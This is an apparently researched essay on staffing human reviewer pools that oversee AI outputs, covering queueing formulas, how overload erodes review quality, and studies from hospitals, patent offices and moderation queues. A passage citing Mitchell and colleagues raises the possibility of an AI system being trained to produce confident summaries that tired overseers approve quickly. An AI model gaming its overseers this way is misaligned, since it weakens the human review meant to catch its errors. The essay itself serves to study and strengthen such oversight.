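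A staffing rule that the Copenhagen Telephone Company was using by 1913 explains much of this variation. It sets the number of staff at *a* + β√*a*, where *a* is again the number of people the work would keep busy and β depends on how costly delay is. If an hour of delay costs ten times as much as an hour of staff time, β is about 1.7. For work that would keep 400 agents busy, the rule gives 434 agents and 92% utilisation. For work that would keep nine reviewers busy, it gives 14 reviewers and 64% utilisation, although the costs of delay and staff are the same. An 80% limit is therefore only a convention unless someone has calculated it for the specific pool.

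### Early and late warnings

The average wait lags behind the current wait because it covers only cases that reviewers have already opened, which arrived when the queue was shorter. On the day at 110% of capacity, leaving aside ordinary random waits, the cases opened by midday have waited 11 minutes on average. The oldest case still in the queue has waited 22 minutes, and a case that arrives at midday, behind 40 others, will wait 24 minutes. A manager can calculate the wait for a new case at any time by dividing the backlog by the number of cases the pool completes per hour.

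The blog post recommends watching the ratio of arrivals to completions, since a ratio that stays above 1.0 means the backlog is growing. On the overloaded day it is 1.1 from early in the morning, before anyone has waited long. However, chance alone can produce the same ratio in a single hour. The ratio also can't show how close a pool is to its limit. Over a long period, completions equal arrivals in any queue that isn't growing, so the ratio is about 1.0 at both 80% and 95% utilisation. Utilisation gives an earlier warning, if the organisation calculates it with a realistic review time.

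If reviewers choose easy cases first, the average wait may fall while a difficult case stays in the queue for a week. The age of the oldest case can reveal this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the age of the queue together with approvals per hour, the time spent on each case and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. These measures should be read together because reviewers can keep a queue short by rushing.

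At a warning level, managers find out what is happening and prepare to respond. At an action level, the organisation has to take the steps it decided on in advance, such as adding reviewers or slowing the AI system. The blog post argues that this response must not depend on a meeting, because a queue can grow faster than managers can arrange a meeting.

For the ten reviewers with a ten-minute limit, a backlog of 17 cases means that the next case to arrive will probably wait too long. During the day, a backlog of 17 could therefore trigger action, and a backlog of ten, or a six-minute wait, could trigger a warning. Even at 86% utilisation, the backlog will reach 17 about 4% of the time by chance, so the first action should be easy to reverse.

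Hiring needs a much earlier warning. Gans and colleagues report that call centres often take two or three months to recruit and train an agent, and that many lose more than half their staff in a year. If the number of cases grows by 30% a year, it will rise by about 7% in three months. A pool with an action level of 86% should therefore start hiring at about 80%, or earlier if reviewers are likely to leave.

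## How overload changes reviewers' judgement

Ten reviewers are at 90% utilisation when they get 90 cases an hour and spend six minutes on each. Suppose arrivals double to 180 an hour and the reviewers, seeing the queue grow, cut their time to three minutes per case. A dashboard that multiplies arrivals by the average recorded review time still shows 90%. By the Erlang C formula, the mean wait even falls from four minutes to two.

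If a proper check takes six minutes, true utilisation is 180%. Reviewers who kept to six minutes would complete at most 100 cases an hour, and the backlog would grow by 80 every hour, which any manager would notice. When reviewers hurry instead, they avoid the backlog but make errors that nobody sees. Managers therefore have to calculate utilisation from the time a proper check takes, measured when the pool isn't busy and again whenever the cases change.

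Bartolucci and Vivo, whose queueing model also covers the quality of review, give a formula for the errors. After *r* minutes of review, the probability that a case still contains an undetected error is

*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞)e^(−κ*r*)

Here *p*₀ is the probability of an error with no review at all, *p*∞ is the part that no amount of review removes, and κ measures the reviewer's skill at finding errors. Each extra minute removes fewer errors than the one before. With *p*₀ = 5%, *p*∞ = 0.5% and κ = 0.4 per minute, the two situations compare as follows:

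| | 90 cases an hour, six minutes each | 180 cases an hour, three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation at the recorded review time | 90% | 90% |
| Utilisation at the proper review time | 90% | 180% |
| Wrong outputs arriving per hour | 4.5 | 9 |
| Errors caught per hour | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Errors missed per hour | 0.8 | 3.3 |

These values are illustrative, and a real pool would have to measure its own. Missed errors quadruple because there are twice as many cases and each is about twice as likely to leave review with an error. The number of errors caught also rises by about half, so a manager who counts only catches would think the pool had improved. The share of errors caught falls from 82% to 63%, but the manager can't calculate that without knowing how many errors arrived.

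### When checking less is rational

The reviewers in this example need not be lazy. Bartolucci and Vivo consider how long a reviewer should spend on one output when every minute delays the cases behind it. Let π be the reviewer's estimate, after a quick look, of the probability that the output is wrong. Let *K* be the loss from a missed error, and θ the loss that each minute of review imposes on everyone else in the queue. This part of the model leaves out undetectable errors, so *r* minutes of review cut the expected loss from π*K* to π*K*e^(−κ*r*).

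The first moments of review reduce that loss at a rate of κ*K*π per minute. Starting is worthwhile only if this exceeds θ, which gives a threshold for checking at all:

π* = θ / (κ*K*)

Outputs below the threshold pass unread. Above it, the best review time is

*r** = (1/κ) ln(κ*K*π/θ)

θ is small in a quiet pool because few cases are waiting. As the pool fills up, θ rises, and reviewers pass more outputs unread and spend less time checking the rest. If κ is 0.4 per minute, doubling θ shortens each of these checks by about 1.7 minutes and doubles the risk that remains afterwards.

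The threshold θ can rise even when the number of outputs stays the same, if more of them look risky. In one of the paper's illustrations, such a change raises utilisation only from 50% to 62%, but raises θ from about 11% to 33%. An output with a 20% chance of being wrong would therefore be checked in the first setting but not in the second.

This is a mathematical result without field data. What counts as "rational" also depends on whose costs *K* includes. A lender that counts its own losses but ignores the harm to a wrongly refused applicant will set *K* too low, and halving *K* doubles the threshold for a given θ. A reviewer whose manager measures only speed may care even less. Passing cases unread can also change their legal status, because the ICO's draft guidance treats an unchecked refusal as a solely automated decision.

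Hurrying may not save time, since reviewers must later repair some of the errors they miss. The full reviewer time per case is *r* + *p*(*r*)μ, where μ is the average time needed to repair a missed error. If the same ten reviewers do the repairs, at half an hour each, utilisation rises from 90% to 94% at six minutes per case and from 90% to 107% at three minutes, which is more work than they can complete even at the faster pace.

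Repairs also make working times uneven. In Bartolucci and Vivo's earlier example, this lengthened waits although AI cut the average time per task, an effect they call the "variance wedge". Using *v* again for the unevenness of working times, τ for their mean and ρ for utilisation, waits are shorter with AI only if

(1 + *v*_AI)/(1 + *v*_manual) < (τ_manual/τ_AI)² × (1 − ρ_AI)/(1 − ρ_manual)

In that example, with the manual team 50% utilised, the left side is 2.05 and the right side is 1.59. To test this, an organisation needs records that link each repair to the original case. Errors that customers or another department have to deal with never appear in the pool's figures, so the AI looks cheaper than it is.

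### Hospital staff under load

Much of the field evidence on whether people speed up when they are busy comes from hospitals. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) uses data from an American teaching hospital. Across about 17,000 trips, porters who moved patients between departments worked about 3% faster when load rose by 20%. Among 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients, a 10% rise in load was associated with a stay about 20% shorter.

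Kc and Terwiesch also measured "overwork", meaning load above the usual level over the preceding hours or days, and found that it had the opposite effect on speed. Porters slowed down after four busy hours, and when the surgery unit had run 1% above normal for a week, patients stayed about six hours longer. A manager who sees staff keep up on the first busy day may therefore overestimate how much they can do by the fifth.

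Overwork was also associated with more deaths in hospital, while current load had no detectable effect on them. By the paper's formula, a unit that had run ten percentage points above its usual occupancy had a death rate about 2.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 6.8%, although the estimate is imprecise. High load led to earlier discharge, which was linked to a small increase in deaths after patients went home. The porters are the simplest case of people working faster, but the hospital kept no record of their mistakes, so we don't know whether they made more as they sped up.

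Average times can also hide opposite changes. In *Doctors Under Load*, Batt and Terwiesch (2012) found that crowding in an emergency department slowed common tasks such as collecting laboratory samples, while staff changed how they treated patients to speed things up. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a study of 203 Californian hospitals, found that patients stayed longer as occupancy rose, until a tipping point beyond which hospitals discharged them early. In a busy review pool, the average time could similarly stay stable if computers slowed down while reviewers spent less time reading.

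Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2015), in *Stress on the Ward*, explain why harm might appear suddenly. A hospital first uses spare beds to absorb extra patients. Managers then arrange overtime, hire temporary staff and cancel planned operations, and doctors and nurses work harder. Once these buffers run out, staff knowingly cut corners, and stress impairs their memory and attention.

Kuntz and colleagues tested this on 82,280 patients with six dangerous conditions, such as stroke and pneumonia, in 83 German hospitals. They estimated a tipping point at 92.5% bed occupancy. About 17% of the patients were exposed to occupancy above that level in their first week, and it accounted for one in seven deaths in that group. The analysis allowed for the possibility that busy doctors send healthier patients home, which would leave sicker ones behind and make crowding look more dangerous than it is.

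Copying 92.5% into a rule for reviewer pools would be a mistake because it measures occupied beds, not each person's workload, and it may not even suit other hospitals. In *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality*, Sharma, Moffa and colleagues (2022) objected to using one threshold for all hospitals. They analysed 1.15 million stays in 102 Swiss hospitals and counted a day as busy if it was at or above the 85th percentile for that hospital. These cut-offs ranged from 42% to 96% of the hospital's busiest day. Each additional busy day raised the odds of death within 14 days by 2%. This supports the link between crowding and harm, but it doesn't show that risk jumps at the 85th percentile, because Sharma and colleagues chose that cut-off themselves.

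Reviewer pools still have buffers, and the first is spare time. Until it runs out, reviewers can take more cases without shortening any check. Errors could therefore rise sharply near full utilisation, even though *p*(*r*) is a smooth curve. The rise starts earlier if reviewers speed up as soon as they see a queue, as the porters did before they were all busy.

### Patent examiners with half the time

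Patent examination resembles case review more closely. An examiner reads an application, searches for earlier inventions and decides whether to grant the patent. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used the US Patent Office's practice of giving examiners less time per application each time they rise a pay grade. For patent applications in artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade 7 to 23.4 hours at grade 14.

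The study covers about 9,000 patent examiners and more than a million applications, and compares each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners don't simply get better inventions. As promotions roughly halved the time allowed per application, grant rates rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, against an overall average of 68%. The 10-point estimate adjusts for the examiner's years of experience.

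Several other results suggest that the extra grants were mistakes. With less time, examiners found a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because examiners have to piece together several earlier documents. The patents they granted were also less likely to be approved in Europe and Japan, where offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application.

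Promotion changes supervision as well as time, and weaker supervision might make examiners more lenient, but it can't explain the whole increase in grant rates. Examiners who reach the top two steps can sign off some or all of their decisions without a supervisor. Grant rates had already risen by grade 12, before examiners could sign any alone.

Time pressure pushed patent examiners towards approval because American law requires them to grant a patent unless they can state why the application fails. Most AI review queues also default to approval. California's No Robo Bosses Act reverses this default, so time pressure under the Act should lead to fewer outputs being used.

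The study shows that experienced professionals with legal duties can work at a pace where having less time changes their decisions, and that they may do so for years without a visible crisis. Its figure of 10 to 19 points should not be applied directly to a six-minute check of a benefit claim.

### Repeated alerts and hurried advice

Doctors who ignore warnings from their software are often said to have "alert fatigue". In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for it. One was overload, which would make doctors accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complex cases or more uninformative alerts. The other was desensitisation, in which doctors respond less to any alert as they get used to it.

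One study examined three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York, covering almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. For each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient, acceptance fell by another 10%. Acceptance was unrelated to how many patients or visits a clinician had in a year, and it didn't decline over the months after the clinics introduced a new reminder.

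The lack of a workload effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because a part-time doctor with 800 visits a year may be as rushed in each hour as a full-time one with 2,000. The study also doesn't show which reminders deserved acceptance, and it may be sensible to dismiss the third reminder about a vaccine the patient has refused. The results on repetition are still useful to anyone who repeatedly sends a pool the same borderline case or type of false flag.

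Asking staff whether they feel tired of alerts may not reveal the problem. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* blamed alert fatigue on time pressure and information overload, among other things. But some felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Similarly, a reviewer who no longer reads the files might report a comfortable workload.

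Experiments can vary time limits and AI advice separately. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later while seeing an AI estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

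Time pressure did not increase that 7%, but it made the resulting errors larger because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's number. A manager who only counted how often the AI misled people would therefore have missed the effect. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when working with it relied on it more.

Researchers disagree about how generally time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that it increases reliance on external tools robust, and uses this effect to validate a new measure of reliance. In its experiment, 40 people had either one hour or four to build web applications with AI tools, and a valid measure should score the one-hour group higher. Rosbach and colleagues call the earlier findings mixed, because people in some studies relied on automation less when time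 was short. Some advice takes longer to check than the task takes to do, so a hurried person may either accept the advice or ignore it.

### Separating overload from bias and fatigue

Overload, automation bias and fatigue can all lead a reviewer to approve a wrong output, but they have different remedies. Adding reviewers would relieve overload but may not reduce automation bias. Withholding the AI's recommendation would reduce that bias but wouldn't give reviewers more time. A break helps a tired reviewer even if the queue is short.

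The studies differ in how well they separate these causes:

| Study | What varied | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frakes and Wasserman | Hours allowed per application | Time pressure from automation bias, since examiners had no AI advice | Other effects of promotion |
| Kc and Terwiesch | Current load and load over earlier hours or days | Present pressure from accumulated fatigue | Which decisions went wrong |
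| Kuntz and colleagues | Share of beds occupied | High from moderate occupancy | Whether haste, stress or lack of equipment caused the deaths |
| Ancker and colleagues | Number and repetition of alerts | Repetition from gradual desensitisation | Whether dismissals were correct |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Time limit and AI advice | Time pressure from automation bias | Fatigue over a full shift |

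None of these studies separates all three causes. The Claude Code testers described earlier refused fewer dangerous commands after answering 50 or more requests. This looks more like fatigue or habit than overload, because the experiment did not depend on a growing queue. An organisation could learn more by giving its own reviewers seeded cases under different conditions. If misses rise with the pace at any hour, the reviewers need more time per case. If misses rise late in the shift at a constant pace, the shift is probably too long. If misses fall when the AI's recommendation is hidden, automation bias is part of the cause.

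Pools that supervise many AI agents may face all three problems together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. Reviewers start to trust the output too readily, approve requests by reflex, disengage, and eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can last a long time before any serious error gets through, so a clean incident record is poor evidence that a pool is reviewing well.

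More agents produce more requests, and each request may take longer to check because the reasons for it are spread over several agents' logs. If requests double and the time needed for a proper review rises from six minutes to nine, a pool that was at 60% utilisation would need to run at 180%, though its manager may notice only the doubling. How reviewers behave under such a load is uncertain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence it uses on oversight predates agents that work on long tasks.

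### Too little work

Reviewers with plenty of time can also miss errors, as Bainbridge's point about vigilance and the study with hidden mammograms suggest. Naito argues that better AI can make this worse, because inspectors miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer, and checking each output carefully can become more expensive. He cites a separate analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which found that an employer has to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate.

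Idle reviewers and rare errors are different problems, although people often discuss them together. A reviewer who gets a case every 20 seconds but sees only one error a month is overloaded and will also find it hard to stay alert. Hiring more reviewers would give her time to read each file but wouldn't make errors more frequent. Seeded cases might help her stay alert. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests reserving some decisions for people to make themselves, which might also help by keeping their skills in use.

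The evidence that low workload harms performance comes mainly from other jobs. Kuntz and colleagues cite a study of restaurant waiters by Tan and Netessine, in which performance had a curved relationship with workload and cutting staff could increase revenue. This is a weak argument for keeping reviewers busy, because a waiter's sales are a poor proxy for the quality of a loan review. Still, it suggests that an organisation should check the quality of decisions made in quiet hours before assuming that a nearly empty queue produces the best ones.

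Better AI doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors. In Naito's example, AI-assisted development triples the applications to a review agency while better screening halves its error rate, so the agency makes 50% more harmful approvals.

### A threshold based on review quality

A quality threshold would limit the errors that reach people after review. The organisation would set the highest acceptable share of reviewed cases with an undetected error, find the shortest review time that stays within that limit, and use that time to calculate utilisation.

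Suppose the organisation accepts an error rate of 1%. With the illustrative values, *p*(*r*) falls to 1% after about 5.5 minutes, so ten reviewers can handle at most 109 cases an hour, and fewer once the organisation allows for random rushes. At 180 cases an hour, utilisation is about 165%. If the organisation wanted 0.4% instead, no amount of review time would be enough, because 0.5% of cases contain errors that the reviewers can't find. It would have to give them better evidence or improve the AI system.

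The effect of review time on accuracy is hard to measure from ordinary logs. Reviewers spend longer on difficult cases, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so slow review could appear to cause errors. If busy periods also bring harder cases, as Bartolucci and Vivo expect in work such as urgent legal review, the effect of overload can be hard to separate from that of case difficulty.

Seeded cases avoid this if the organisation randomly assigns comparable ones to different paces. In the example, reviewers catch 82% of errors at six minutes a case and 63% at three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the pool would need about 85 wrong seeded cases at each pace, or 170 in total. If these made up 5% of a queue of 90 cases an hour, the test would take about 38 working hours. Fitting the whole curve requires several more paces, including a very slow one to estimate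 *p*∞. Hurried tests should use closed cases in a copy of the queue.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a simpler comparison that needs no curve. Experts with enough time decide a sample of past cases, and the organisation compares their answers with what reviewers catch under normal load. The gap shows how much the reviewers miss, but some of it may come from the experts' greater knowledge. Giving the same reviewers ample time for part of the sample would separate the effect of pace from that of skill.

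Whichever method it uses, the organisation also has to record the time of day, how long each reviewer has been working, how busy the previous days were, and whether the AI's recommendation was visible. Without these records, it can see that the catch rate is falling but can't tell whether to lower the caseload or shorten the shift. The measured threshold will also go out of date. A new version of the AI system may make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to spot, which lowers both *p*₀ and κ. The old review time could then be too short even though the system has improved.

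## Dedicated reviewers compared with a shared pool

Once an organisation knows how much review time its high-risk cases need, it must still decide whether to assign them to dedicated reviewers or to a shared pool that also handles other work.

### The argument for dedicated staff

The usual case for a dedicated pool has four premises and a conclusion:

1. High-risk cases need skills that few reviewers have.
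2. They need longer and steadier attention than bulk cases.
3. When the same people also handle bulk cases, the bulk work crowds out the high-risk work.
4. An organisation can train, test and hold responsible a small, named group more easily than a large and changing one.
5. High-risk cases should therefore go to people who review nothing else during a shift.

Rare skill is a good reason to limit who may take a case, but a weaker reason to limit what else that person does. California requires a competent clinician to decide insurance denials, but that clinician can also see patients. The need for practice is a better reason to give the work to a small group. If 20 unusual cases arrive each week and 40 reviewers share them, each reviewer sees one every two weeks, whereas four reviewers would each see five a week. The drawback, as at DWP, is that the small group sees few ordinary cases.

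Long cases need protected time, and the EDPS asks whether operators are free of other tasks during oversight. But managers can also protect that time in a shared pool by assigning one file at a time and not counting how many each person finishes. A whole shift of similar files may even reduce attention, because people quickly tire of watching for rare events.

A priority rule, under which whoever becomes free takes the high-risk case first, solves only part of the crowding-out problem because it determines when the review starts but not how long it lasts. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute spent on one case delays everyone behind it, so a long line of bulk cases gives a reviewer a reason to hurry through a high-risk file. In a dedicated pool, only other high-risk applicants wait behind that file. A shared pool can't easily provide the same protection without adding staff until the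 bulk queue is short.

A small group takes less time to test. At 50 seeded cases per reviewer and fifteen minutes per case, testing four people takes 50 hours of review time, and testing 40 takes 500. But each of the four decides a quarter of the high-risk cases, so a careless reviewer affects ten times as many people as they would in a pool of 40. A named team is also easy for managers to blame for a bad system, a risk that Green raised.

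These premises support a limited group of qualified reviewers with protected time. Whether these reviewers should do no other work depends on the drawbacks of separating them from everyone else.

### What sharing saves

In the earlier example, ten reviewers shared one queue at 80% utilisation, and six-minute cases waited about 1.2 minutes on average. If the organisation splits the reviewers into two pools of five and sends half the cases to each, utilisation is still 80%, but by the Erlang C formula the mean wait rises to about 3.3 minutes. The 5% of cases that wait longest wait more than 14 minutes instead of more than six. Waits get longer because a reviewer in one pool can be idle while cases wait in the other. One extra reviewer in each pool would bring the mean wait back below a minute.

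High-risk cases are seldom half the work. If they make up a fifth of it, keeping both pools at 80% leaves only two reviewers for them:

| Arrangement | Mean wait, high-risk cases | Mean wait, other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ten share one queue, in order of arrival | 1.2 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Ten share one queue, high-risk cases first | 0.3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Two dedicated reviewers, eight for the rest | 10.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

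On waiting time alone, the shared pool with a priority rule is better for both groups. A third dedicated reviewer would cut the high-risk wait from 10.7 minutes to 1.2, but the reviewers in that pool would then be busy only 53% of the time.

An absence also affects a small pool more. If one of ten reviewers is ill, utilisation rises from 80% to 89%. From the same starting point, one absence raises it to 100% in a pool of five and 160% in a pool of two.

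If the deadline is a day or more away, a few minutes hardly matter, and the main benefit of sharing reviewers is cover for absences and sudden rushes.

### Cases of very different length

Sharing saves less when some reviews take much longer than others. Smith and Whitt (1981), in *Resource Sharing for Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, proved for standard queueing models that merging two queues is efficient if service times in both follow the same distribution. If the distributions differ, many short cases can get stuck behind a few long ones, and if the long cases are rare and slow enough, merging can lengthen the average wait without limit. *Sharing Servers in Non-Markovian Queueing Systems with Delay Objectives* (1988) compares the staff needed to meet each queue's own delay target. By that measure too, one team can efficiently serve several queues as long as their service times don't differ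 too much.

An example by van Dijk and van der Sluis (2008), in *To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers*, gives an idea of how much is too much. One agent takes one-minute calls and another takes ten-minute calls. There are ten times as many short calls, so both agents have the same workload and are 83% utilised. The mean waits, in minutes, are:

| Arrangement | Short calls | Long calls | All calls |
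|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queues | 2.50 | 25.00 | 4.55 |
| One merged queue | 6.15 | 6.15 | 6.15 |
| Separate queues, but an idle agent helps the other | 3.66 | 8.58 | 4.11 |
| The best rule they found for helping | 2.24 | 10.03 | 2.95 |

Merging the queues makes the average wait longer because 91% of the calls are short. With one agent for each kind of call, merging shortens the average wait only if long calls last no more than about five times as long as short ones, and it shortens the wait for both kinds only if the ratio is no more than about three. Larger groups gain more from merging. In simulations with the same ten-to-one difference in call length and 90% utilisation, separate queues gave shorter average waits with two groups of five agents, the two arrangements gave equal waits with 20 agents per group, and merging was slightly better with 30 per group.

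Merging the queues cut the wait for long calls from 25 minutes to about six, but made callers with simple problems wait longer. Long cases are usually the high-risk ones, so this result does not support dedicated high-risk reviewers. An organisation that goes by the average wait over all cases could keep its queues apart, which would help the simple cases but make people with serious ones wait four times as long. It should compare the waits for each class separately and decide how much an extra minute matters in each.

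### Slower generalists and shared responsibility

The comparison so far assumes that reviewers work equally fast in both arrangements. Reviewers in a shared pool may be slower because they have more rules to remember and see each kind of case less often. *The Value of Partial Resource Pooling* (Ata and Van Mieghem, 2009) points out that in parcel delivery, separate networks allow specialisation and reduce complexity.

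Even a small slowdown can cancel the benefit of sharing. If the ten reviewers in the shared pool need 6.6 minutes per case instead of six, their utilisation rises to 88% and the mean wait to about 3.4 minutes, slightly longer than with two specialised pools of five. Few managers would notice the extra 36 seconds of review time per case unless they timed it.

People may also put less effort into a queue that belongs to nobody. The best evidence comes from a hospital emergency department in northern California, where Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, studied about 231,000 patients between 2007 and 2010. At first, patients with serious conditions waited in a common queue, and a triage nurse assigned them to a doctor when a bed became free. From August 2008, the nurse assigned each patient to a doctor as soon as she had assessed the urgency of the case.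 Doctors could now see their own waiting patients on the screen, and each had a fixed set of beds and two designated nurses. The triage nurse still assigned patients in strict rotation, even if one doctor had people waiting and another had an empty bed.

Waits became shorter under the new system, although queueing theory predicts longer ones. According to the published version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, the average stay fell by 17% and the average wait by 9%, relative to a part of the same department that treated less serious cases and did not change its system. For a typical patient of medium severity, the stay was 39 minutes shorter and the wait four minutes shorter. The 2013 draft put the fall in length of stay at 10%, so the exact size depends on the analysis, but both versions found a clear improvement.

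Interviews and observations suggested that doctors managed their beds more actively once the people in the waiting room were their own patients. Pay doesn't explain the change, since they earned a flat rate per shift. Under the old system, a doctor near the end of a shift could slow down and leave the waiting patients to whoever came next, whereas under the new one those patients were already assigned to that doctor.

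In this study, though, "dedicated" means that each doctor had a separate queue. The doctors in the main department still treated the same range of patients. The result therefore supports giving each file a named owner early on, which managers can also do in a shared pool, but it is not evidence for specialist teams. The fixed beds and nurses may also account for some of the improvement.

Reviewers probably have less scope to speed up their work than doctors do, except in cases with several steps, such as asking an applicant for documents. Faster work could also be less careful. The published study includes extra analyses to rule out skimped or poorer care as the explanation, and an organisation that tries this with reviewers should use seeded cases to check whether they are becoming less careful.

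### Boredom and loss of skill

Dedicated reviewers may get worse at checking an AI system because they spend all their time doing it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) sum up this concern as "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who oversee AI agents, and argue that the decline can also affect the system. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, they may train the AI to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly.

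This is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as programmers and essay writers. They want the task finished, so they have a reason to approve whatever the AI proposes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it, which favours separate reviewers. How much skill reviewers lose probably depends on what their work involves. Those who read the evidence and reach their own view, as DWP's reviewers are meant to do, keep practising their skills, unlike reviewers who only confirm recommendations.

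Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that search engine users evaluate a document, while an agent's overseer has to authorise actions and follow a multi-step plan as it happens. This reply is reasonable for agents, but a reviewer with one finished case file is in some ways closer to a search engine user.

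Reviewers can become bored even in a short session. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, and later considered this inefficient. They reported feeling bored, tired, stressed or useless, although some were hopeful about the time that AI might save. The task allowed less than 15 seconds per answer, so some of the frustration may have come from the pace rather than from oversight itself.

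One participant decided to look for students who would fail because of an AI error, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. This is mildly encouraging for high-risk pools, where every mistake matters to somebody. But participants also preferred to choose which answers to check, and reviewers who must decide every case themselves can't do that. The workshops had only 12 participants, most of them students or young researchers, so they provide some evidence about what makes oversight unpleasant but not about how a year of it affects a reviewer's accuracy.

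Faas and colleagues suggest combining dull oversight work with other tasks. A dedicated pool often has time for them. The three reviewers at 53% utilisation have about 11 spare hours between them in an eight-hour day, which they could use for second reviews or for deciding cases without AI. They would need to be able to put that work aside when an urgent case arrived.

### Rotation and reserves

One compromise is to dedicate reviewers to a queue for a shift or a week and then move them to other work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. The second option seems better for keeping skills. A fraud reviewer who spends a week resetting passwords gets a rest but doesn't practise the skills she needs for fraud cases. If she instead interviews ordinary claimants and decides their cases without AI, she also relearns what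 an honest claim looks like.

Rotation requires more qualified people. To keep four reviewers on duty when each spends one week in three on the queue, an organisation needs 12. Testing them would take 150 hours at the earlier rate instead of 50, and each would decide an average of fewer than two of the 20 unusual cases each week. Managers could set the length of a turn based on when catch rates on seeded cases start to fall. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence of declining skill, so a break would be a more proportionate response than retraining.

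Another compromise is a small dedicated pool with cross-trained reserves, who normally work elsewhere but can take high-risk cases when needed. In the call-centre example, under the best rule that van Dijk and van der Sluis found, agents help each other when they have no calls of their own, and the agent for long calls also switches to short ones whenever three or more are waiting. Both kinds of call then wait less than in separate queues. But each agent handles about a third of the other's calls, so they share work regularly rather than only in emergencies. Regular work would also keep reserves in practice, which one high-risk case a month would not do.

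A high-risk queue needs a different rule, because van Dijk and van der Sluis chose theirs to minimise the average wait over all calls. Their rule takes the long-call agent away from long calls when many short ones are waiting, and a dedicated pool should prevent this crowding-out. It would be safer to let trained bulk reviewers help with high-risk cases but seldom let high-risk reviewers help with bulk cases.

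Managers can also limit how often they use reserves. The Dutch motoring association ANWB had four regional call centres, which answered 73% of calls within 30 seconds when they worked separately. According to van Dijk and van der Sluis, passing waiting calls immediately to available agents in other regions raised this to 98%, but 60% of calls then went to agents who knew the caller's region less well. If calls were passed on only after waiting 28 seconds, the centres still answered 96% within 30 seconds, and only 20% went to another region.

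A reviewer pool could similarly keep each high-risk case for its dedicated staff until the deadline approaches. The handover must leave borrowed reviewers enough time to read the file properly, whereas a call-center agent can start helping as soon as they answer the phone. Borrowed reviewers may also bring habits from their usual queue that don't suit the new one.

### Meta's queues and OpenAI's small team

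Facebook, now Meta, has used an arrangement somewhere between dedicated and shared pools for moderating posts. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulation the company built to plan this work. Most decisions about posts aren't high-risk in the sense used here, but the staffing problem is similar. Each queue holds posts that have something in common, such as language or suspected violation. Reviewers can take only the posts they have the skills for, but many qualify for several queues. The company can therefore restrict difficult content to qualified reviewers and still give them other work.

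In the simulation, a system running close to capacity is sensitive to how queues are assigned. In one example, reviewers in Texas handle queue A, while those in India and the Philippines share queues B and C. Moving queue B to Texas, with no change in total reviewer hours, raises utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6% and the average time from a post's arrival to a decision from 189 seconds to 1,343. A manager who moved the queue for a good reason, such as time zones, might not expect decisions to take seven times as long.

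Makhijani and colleagues also compare two ways of dividing reviewers' time. If reviewers always take work from the highest-ranked queue, a lower-ranked one can get little or no review because the people qualified for it are busy elsewhere. The other way is to divide their time by percentage. In a simulation of 51 queues in three groups, a reviewer asking for work had a 40% chance of getting it from one group and a 60% chance of getting it from the other two. Strict ranking produced more valuable reviews when reviewers were scarce, but percentages did better when there were more reviewers, because they reached an important group that had been ranked last.

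Reserving a percentage of reviewer time for a high-risk queue partly protects it from being crowded out by other queues, without giving it its own staff. It doesn't stop reviewers from hurrying through each case.

OpenAI has described a more specialised arrangement for conversations in which ChatGPT users appear to be planning violence. In an August 2025 post, quoted by the journalist Noor Al-Sibai in Futurism, the company wrote that it sends such conversations to "a small team trained on our usage policies". The team can ban accounts, and the company may refer a case to the police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Reporting someone to the police can seriously affect that person's life, but failing to report a real threat may lead to someone else's death.

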